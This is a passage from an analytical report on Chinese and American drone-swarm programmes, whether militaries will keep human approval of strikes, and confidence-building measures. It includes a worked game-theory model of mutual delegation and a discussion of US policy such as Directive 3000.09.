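The third premise is the weakest. The writers Bresnick studied appeared to favour building these weapons despite their fears, because they saw them as the PLA's best chance of winning. Some wanted more autonomy because jamming breaks the links between drones and ground stations. Xi has also agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, yet The Washington Times (2025) reported that the American analyst Larry Wortzel sees an aggressive push in PLA writings towards using AI in operational and tactical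 attacks. Wortzel calls these policies contradictory, but a leader who cares most about the largest decisions could hold both.

The doubts in the CSET study are mostly technical. Any military would share the PLA's reasons to hesitate, and engineers may remove some of them. If the Party's demand for control were the main obstacle to delegation, better software would make less difference.

### Missing standards and staged exercises

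Some PLA and defence-industry writers in Bresnick's study also raised more practical complaints. They wrote that developers were building uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles without adequate standards, and that the PLA lacked common rules for data and for testing intelligent weapons. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the navy recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. The standard that the Chinese Institute of Command and Control issued in 2025 supplies some of the missing rules by setting out a method for scoring swarms, but it does not regulate who may approve their strikes.

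China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and several authors warned that training data from exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so software might behave differently in battle. Some of the data may also be false. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026).

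Scripted exercises are especially harmful to a swarm programme. If the mock enemy always jams the same frequency at the same minute, officers learn when to expect it, and nobody finds out what the drones do when they lose contact unexpectedly. The unit can then report a success that gives commanders little evidence of how far to trust the software.

The PLA also needs people who can run the equipment. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) lists a lack of talent and of trustworthy data among the obstacles to AI-enabled command. The cadets who nearly lost a drone in strong wind in September 2026 were only learning, but a brigade that had to expand quickly would depend on people about as inexperienced.

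These weaknesses should slow the fielding of swarms, but they may not preserve human control once the PLA has fielded them. If operators are poorly trained, the PLA has a reason to buy software that requires less of them. Where no regulation defines strike approval, a unit may end up using the manufacturer's default.

### The distrust argument

The argument that Party control will hasten delegation starts from the people the Party has to rely on:

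1. China's leaders doubt the competence or loyalty of their officers.
2. Software follows rules that people at the top have set.
3. A leader who doubts an officer would rather leave a decision to such software.
4. So the PLA may let swarms make decisions that it would not leave to junior commanders.

CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, supports the first premise. According to Lim, it concludes that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Nouwens similarly says that leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyalty if corruption persists in the high ranks.

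The best objection is that leaders who distrust their officers can look for better ones. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) describes how Saddam Hussein stopped purging officers and began promoting them on merit once he feared losing the war with Iran, and how the Iraqi army improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988. Chinese leaders promoted more officers with combat experience after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. This remedy is slower for Xi, because few Chinese officers now have any combat experience.

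The second premise is true of only part of the software. A headquarters can set the area, the time limit and the kinds of target, and the drones will apply those rules every time. But software that recognises missile launchers has usually learned what they look like from pictures, not from a rule that a general wrote. Leaders would also have to trust the engineers who trained the software, the suppliers who sold it and the technicians who loaded it, any of whom could be incompetent or corrupt.

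Generative AI may also validate choices a commander has already made and ignore the alternatives, a PLA Daily article warned, according to the South China Morning Post. A planning system that did this would pass a headquarters' mistake on to the swarm faster than a sceptical captain would.

The third premise overlooks the compromise of using AI to supervise or advise officers. Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, not to delegate them, and that AI could let senior leaders monitor operations in detail. Such monitoring would reduce their need to replace officers with AI.

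Mayer's article is a short commentary and describes no method. It cites a 2022 work by the scholar Taylor Fravel for its central claim about the textbook, but the only Fravel work in its reference list is a 2020 article. The claim is therefore more useful as a hypothesis about the Party than as evidence of doctrine.

PLA purchasing fits the compromise fairly well. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and finds requests for software to support tactical decisions, including targeting. The Emerging Technology Observatory found another request, for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of uncrewed vehicles. These requests show only what units wanted to buy. Decision-support software can leave strike approval with an officer, but an officer who always accepts its recommendations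 has handed over the decision in practice.

The PLA's own newspaper, PLA Daily, rejects the idea of replacing commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for particular phrases. The number of articles giving the human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, mainly because the newspaper wrote more about AI. Articles mentioning AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share affirming the commander's authority grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent.

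Its reasoning is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. These articles used language about operations more than 20 times as often as language about Party control, although Lim cautions that officers can defend their political standing in professional terms. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, so the articles show what the institution is willing to endorse, and leaders who planned to bypass their officers would be unlikely to announce it there.

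### What the purges have done to trust

The distrust argument has become more plausible because Xi has removed so many generals. Miao Hua, who ran the PLA's political work, lost his Party and military posts in October 2025. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Both had combat experience. By then, five of the six generals named to the commission in 2022 had been removed or placed under investigation.

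By August 2026, the commission consisted of Xi and Zhang Shengmin, whose career had been in discipline inspection. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent occupants and nearly half had interim ones.

Xi has combined the removals with political education. On 8 April 2026, he opened the first training programme for senior officers from across the PLA and called for "ideological rectification", a term that recalls Mao's campaign of the 1940s. Morris and colleagues thought Xi's campaign might improve discipline and encourage frank feedback, or might make senior officers even more averse to risk.

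Officers' fear of punishment could slow or hasten delegation. An officer who expects to be punished for any mistake may refuse to launch a swarm without an explicit order from above. The same officer may welcome a swarm whose targets a headquarters has already approved, because the headquarters would be blamed for any mistake.

Purges can also damage the information that AI depends on. Sudduth notes that officers who fear looking disloyal tell leaders what they want to hear, and Lim argues that their false reports will end up in the data behind military AI. Planning software that uses readiness reports would suffer much more than a drone's image recognition, which learns mainly from sensor data. A swarm could therefore identify radars correctly on a mission that a headquarters had planned using false reports about its own brigades.

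The link between the purges and autonomous strikes remains an inference. CETC flew its 67-drone swarm in 2016 and Xi endorsed intelligentization in 2017, years before these removals, so the purges did not start the swarm programme. They could have changed how much authority leaders want to give the swarms, but none of these analysts cites a PLA order or regulation showing such a change. Lim, who connects the purges to AI most directly, calls AI a possible "wager" by Xi. Most of the prominent victims were generals, and leaders who distrust them may not distrust the captains who would launch drones.

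### A swarm that no local officer can alter

Suppose a theatre headquarters, which commands all PLA forces in one region, programs 60 drones and sends them to a coastal brigade. The brigade can launch them when ordered, but its officers cannot change the targets or the limits. The headquarters could write the orders in either of two ways.

| | Six listed radar sites | Any missile launcher in a marked area |
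|---|---|---|
| Headquarters decides | Each target | The type of target, the area and the time limit |
| Software decides | Which drones attack which site | Which objects are launchers, and which to attack |
| Local officer decides | Nothing about the targets | Nothing about the targets |
| Does the control argument allow it? | Yes | Only if leaders accept mistakes inside the area |
| Does the distrust argument favour it? | Yes | Yes, if leaders trust the software to recognise launchers |

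Both arguments lead to the same swarm if its targets are limited to six listed sites. The Party keeps control of the targets, and no captain can disobey by choosing others. A rigidly hierarchical military could adopt such a swarm without changing how it operates, and truthfully say that a human commander had approved every target.

The control and distrust arguments lead to different predictions about whether a headquarters will let software pick the missile launchers. Under the control argument, it will refuse or will insist on approving each one by radio, whereas under the distrust argument it may accept the software's choice to avoid relying on a local officer's. Either outcome is consistent with taking discretion away from the captain, because that discretion can pass to the headquarters or to the drones.

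Drones can refer every doubtful target to headquarters while the radio works. If 20 swarms each found three doubtful targets an hour and each target took an officer five minutes to review, headquarters would need five officers doing nothing else. A theatre command can find five officers, but jamming could cut them off from the drones. That risk is another reason to write broad orders before launch.

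The purges also complicate the distrust argument, which depends on someone reliable at the top writing the rules. Xi has removed people from the level that would write them. If he doubts his theatre commanders, he could have the Central Military Commission approve the orders, but by August 2026 it had no chief of joint staff to plan them. Centralising authority over swarms would then leave more decisions to a very small group with little operational experience.

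The local officer may also know something headquarters does not. If a launcher parks beside a school after headquarters writes its orders, an officer watching the drones' pictures could see the danger but not stop the attack. The PLA could give that officer a button that only halts the attack, so that a disloyal officer could waste a swarm but not redirect it. A leader who feared disloyalty in wartime might still refuse to install the button, because officers who opposed an invasion could use it to delay the attack.

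## How each side's swarm programmes put pressure on the other

The Party's willingness to let drones choose targets will also depend on what it expects American drones to do, and the Pentagon has to make the same judgment about the PLA. Each side relies mostly on the other's speeches, budgets and edited footage, and officials who expect the worst can find support for that view in all three.

### Who has cited whom

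At first, the United States influenced China. In 2016 and 2017, Science and Technology Daily and PLA Daily published articles on American swarm research, including work by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. China Brief cites these articles as evidence that the PLA followed the research closely and wanted both countermeasures and comparable swarms. Kania found that the PLA regarded the US military as its "powerful adversary" and measured its progress against it.

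These articles were about technology and tactics. China Brief does not report that any of them argued the PLA should give up strike approval because the Americans were going to do so. China Brief predicted that the two programmes would diverge, with Chinese swarms aimed at expensive American targets such as aircraft carriers.

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field vast numbers of cheap, expendable drones, as a strategic counter to China, according to Defense One (2026).

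Chinese tests now appear in American arguments too. After CCTV showed NUDT's 200-drone test in January 2026, DroneXL wrote that it should concern anyone following Replicator's troubles. The article warned that the test had almost certainly taken place in easy conditions, but argued that even a swarm half as effective as advertised would change a defender's calculations. In September, Hosford cited CETC's claim about 96 drones as one sign that the PLA was moving towards using more drones without adding crew. Both articles are commentary, and neither shows that a Chinese broadcast changed American policy.

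On 5 June 2026, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI. In it, the White House complained that bureaucracy had slowed American adoption while competitors had been using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It named no country and gave no evidence for the charge, but it clearly used its rivals' supposed lack of human control as a reason to speed up American adoption.

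Other American statements give different reasons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which he presented as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He drew his main lesson from Ukraine (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China as a threat alongside Russia, Iran and North Korea.

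Some of the apparent reactions happened too early to be reactions. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest for software that lets one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles. This was a week before CCTV first showed a single soldier controlling NUDT's swarm, so the contest cannot have been a reply to the broadcast. Both militaries want to fly more drones than they have operators for, and would probably have pursued this software even without a rival.

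### American programmes in late 2026

The Pentagon's Replicator programme went badly. According to DroneXL, an uncrewed boat drifted away after its steering failed, and target-recognition software on other boats failed during drills. Congress criticised the slow progress, and in late 2025 the Pentagon folded the programme into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

In April, the administration asked to raise the office's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the money was part of a $75 billion request for drones and defences against them. In September, DAWG's director still did not know whether the office would get the money and warned that a lapse in funding could halt its momentum, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’*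 (2026). A Chinese analyst who had read only the April request would have badly overestimated what the office had to spend.

Purchases of small drones are further along. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of a second contest. The figure indicates how many drones the Pentagon wants, but not whether they will coordinate or who will approve their strikes.

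Hegseth has also reorganised the management of these programmes. In July he created a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to start operating by 1 October 2027. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 set a 7 January deadline for nominating its commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not pass the necessary law, the memo allows the secretary to "delegate available authorities". In context, this means powers to buy equipment and manage forces, not permission for drones to strike, though a hurried translation could suggest otherwise.

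The contest for control software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is meant to produce software that can task and manage vehicles of different makes on land, at sea and in the air, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). This is harder than what NUDT showed, because a single institution had developed NUDT's entire swarm. In January, DroneXL knew of no reliable software that could do it. The Pentagon will publish the results when the contest ends.

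Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the effort, said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The announcement does not specify whether this operator would approve each strike, each target or only the mission. CCTV did not specify this either when it reported that one technician could control 96 drones.

### What American policy requires of human judgement

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. According to a Department of Defense summary, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used, and the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon can waive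 requirements of the directive, but it must tell Congress within 30 days and explain why, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

None of this requires a person to approve each target. The word "appropriate" can be read broadly, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. An officer could claim to have exercised appropriate judgement whether they approved a strike on one radar or strikes on every radar along a coast.

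The June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to warn Hegseth against a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) credited the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons stay within a geographic area, allow someone to stop an attack, and resist enemy manipulation. His questions included whether DAWG had any staff assigned to prevent civilian harm.

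The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed making the requirement more specific. In June it approved draft legislation that would require operators to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and stop its attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These records could show whether a person or the software chose the target, which film of a swarm does not. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its draft relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

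The draft would be hard to apply to swarms. Suppose separate planning software assigns targets to 50 simple drones, each of which only flies to the coordinates it receives. A lawyer examining one drone would find very little autonomy in it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under that approach, the planning software would need the same review as a drone that picks its own targets.

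The Pentagon has also refused a request from Anthropic, an American AI company, to rule out using the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association describes "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards. Pentagon policy now requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

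This refusal is weak evidence that the Pentagon intends to give up strike approval. A military may want to keep an option that it doesn't plan to use, or may simply object to a company having a veto. But an analyst in Beijing could easily read it as a statement of intent, as some Americans read CCTV's film. Chinese scholars have noticed the dispute. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites an American assessment that the dispute led directly to a clause in the June memorandum that bars companies from disabling AI the military depends on.

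### The argument for matching a rival

Advocates of delegation can use these fears to argue that the rival will let its swarms choose their own targets, and that such swarms will beat forces whose officers approve each strike. They can conclude that a country that holds back will lose ships and battles, so it has to delegate as well. Advocates in both Washington and Beijing can make this argument, each citing the other country as proof.

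As early as 2017, Kania suggested that the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop, and urged the United States to look for ways to reduce the risk of an arms race. The evidence since then is mixed. Some PLA authors want AI to authorise tactical attacks, but a Norinco system shown in November 2024 did not go that far. Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* reports that the system dispatched drones during a PLA exercise, tracked targets and drew up strike plans. According to the video at Norinco's stand, it did almost everything autonomously except give the command to fire.

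The exception is fairly credible because Norinco was trying to impress buyers and had little reason to understate its system's autonomy. But it offers only limited reassurance, since the officer who gives that command may only be confirming the software's choice.

Neither side can rely on the other's restraint to last, because a new order or software update could change a swarm's rules overnight. Being able to change the rules so quickly also makes it less urgent to be the first to let swarms strike without human approval. A military that has built and tested the software can keep requiring approval and loosen its orders only if its rival does. But the rival can see the tests and not the orders, so it may mistake this caution for a decision to delegate.

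Delegating decisions to software wins fights mainly when an enemy jams the radio link and the targets keep moving. But it can do harm if the software is poor. Replicator's boats had trouble recognising targets even in drills where nobody was trying to fool them, and an enemy would use decoys.

Gallego warned that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, so that its government restricts or closes the bases. Losing an airbase in Japan would outweigh the benefit of a swarm sinking two ships. This tactic would probably work less well against the PLA in a war over Taiwan, because the PLA would fight mainly from Chinese territory.

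How much a country is disadvantaged by holding back depends on how else it can counter a swarm. It can try to shoot the drones down, which doesn't require its own swarm to choose targets. DroneXL argues that the relative costs have never favoured the defender, since an air defence missile can cost $1 million and its target $10,000. At those prices, stopping 200 drones with one missile each would cost $200 million, against $2 million for the attacker. But the same article mentions Ukrainian interceptor drones that cost $2,500. Even if the defender used two against each incoming drone, they would cost $1 million, half the price of the swarm.

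That calculation assumes the interceptors can reach the attackers. A small propeller-driven interceptor may not catch an expendable jet, and 200 drones arriving together could get past a crew that has 400 interceptors but can launch only ten a minute. Microwave weapons can disable several drones at once, but DroneXL notes that they have a short range, are limited by humidity, and have difficulty distinguishing friend from foe.

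The Pentagon is trying to improve its defences against drones. A spokesperson promised not to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). A memo the following month was meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding anti-drone weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

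A good defence against a swarm may also require letting software decide when to fire, because a crew cannot approve 200 interceptions one by one in a few minutes. However, the incoming drones have nobody on board. The main risks are hitting friendly drones or a civilian aircraft, and a commander can reduce them by limiting the height, speed and direction of permitted targets. The defender's need for speed therefore does not by itself justify letting attacking swarms choose which ships or vehicles to destroy.

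### A worked game

In a simple game, two militaries each decide whether to keep strike approval or delegate it to their swarms. The game can show how much the choice depends on what each side believes about the other. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better. In each cell, the first number is ours and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
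| We keep approval | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| We delegate | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both keep approval, because neither then has to fear a swarm that attacks by mistake. The worst result is to be the only one holding back. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps approval. The expected payoffs are:

keeping approval = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

delegating = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Delegating is better only when 2 + p is greater than 1 + 3p, that is, when *p* is below one half. If *p* starts at 0.6, keeping approval is worth 2.8 and delegating is worth 2.6, so we keep approval.

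Now the rival broadcasts a video of a swarm hitting a target, in which nobody appears to approve the strike. A delegating rival would release such a video with probability 0.9. A cautious rival would do so with probability 0.7, since it also wants to advertise its drones and its producers may find an officer reading a screen dull. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the rival is cautious is:

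(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.42 / 0.78 ≈ 0.54

The video should worry us slightly, but keeping approval is still the better choice. Suppose instead that our analysts assume a cautious military would nearly always show the officer, and put the chance that a cautious rival would release such a video at only 0.3. The probability that the rival is cautious then falls to 0.18 / 0.54, or about 0.33.

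| | Chance that the rival keeps approval | Value of keeping approval | Value of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 0.60 | 2.80 | 2.60 |
| After the video, read correctly | 0.54 | 2.62 | 2.54 |
| After the video, misread | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

The misreading changes our choice even though the rival has only released a film. If the rival then learns that we have delegated, it gets 1 from keeping approval and 2 from delegating, so it delegates too. Our analysts would probably conclude that they had been right about the rival. Both sides end up with 2 instead of 4.

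Several videos can have the same effect even when analysts judge each one correctly. A second video with the same probabilities would lower *p* from 0.54 to 0.48, just below the threshold, but only if it is independent of the first. Two CCTV films made by the same producers, who never show an officer approving anything, are closer to one piece of evidence than two. An agency that counted every new clip separately could decide to delegate on too little evidence.

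The result assumes that delegating against a cautious rival brings 3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. If a surprise attack by a delegated swarm could decide a war, that payoff might rise to 5. Delegating would then be worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always 1 more than keeping approval. Each side would delegate even if it were certain that the other was cautious, and both would get 2 instead of the 4 from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the original version a stag hunt.

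Which version fits probably depends on the mission. Delegating gains little in strikes on fixed bases, so the payoffs there should be closer to the original ones. Hunting mobile missile launchers under heavy jamming may be closer to the dilemma, because the first side to destroy the other's launchers could gain a lasting advantage.

Better defences change both versions of the game. In the original game, suppose they raise the payoff from 1 to 2.5 for a side that holds back alone. Keeping approval is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and a misread video can do no harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, our defences alone are not enough, because we would still be tempted to delegate against a rival we thought was cautious. The rival's defences would also have to reduce what we could gain by surprise, for example from 5 to 3.5. Each side therefore has some reason to want the other to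 be well defended.

The game treats delegation as a single choice, while real commanders can delegate routing, the division of tasks and the choice of targets separately. It also assumes that each side knows its own payoffs. Neither military has fought a major war with swarms, so both could be wrong about what they would gain by delegating.

### What might restrain both sides

On 30 November 2026 British prime minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham was warning about AI that improves itself, and swarms are at most a small part of that subject.

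China and the United States could probably both accept a general promise of human control without changing their swarms, because each already uses similar language. In the game, a promise does not change *p* if cautious and delegating governments would make it equally readily. The proposals on disclosure and independent checks could be more useful, but governments are less willing to open military programmes to inspectors than any other part of AI. Both countries also declined to back the voluntary declaration on military AI at A Coruña in February.

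A less demanding step would be for each side to notify the other before a large swarm exercise near the other's forces, giving the area, the dates and the number of drones. This would make a ship's crew less likely to mistake an exercise for an attack, but would reveal little about how strikes are approved. It would be more informative to invite observers to a test and let them cut the operators' radio link to see whether the drones break off.

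Suppose a cautious military would agree to such a test with probability 0.8 and a delegating one with probability 0.4. A successful test would raise *p* from the misread 0.33 back to 0.5, where the two choices are equally good. It could not raise *p* much further, because a military could load different software the next day.

Intelligence agencies could also reduce misreading without any agreement. The June memorandum orders American agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including how other governments regulate its use. Learning what orders PLA units train under would give them much better evidence than another video of a swarm launch. But the memorandum directs them to collect information on policies that threaten the United States, so analysts may find it easier to report a dangerous rule than a reassuring one.

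Existing documents offer more support for a shared rule on halting armed swarms. China's 2022 paper states that people must be able to suspend acceptable weapons "at any time". The Senate committee's draft requires a means of terminating an attack, and the June memorandum calls for AI that people can monitor and correct. The two governments could build on these provisions by agreeing that an armed swarm must turn back, or at least stop attacking, when it loses contact with its operators.

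In a war, neither side would have much reason to obey the rule, because the more faithfully a military followed it, the more its opponent would gain by jamming. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, since they seldom know when a link failed.

The rule is more realistic in peacetime and during a crisis, when an accidental attack could start a war and neither side would lose a battle by holding its fire. For example, the two navies could agree to keep their drones at least 10 kilometres from each other's ships and have them turn back if they lose contact for a minute. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in that minute, so even one heading straight for a ship from the edge of the zone would turn back 7.5 kilometres away. The ship's crew could follow this on radar without knowing anything about the drone's software.
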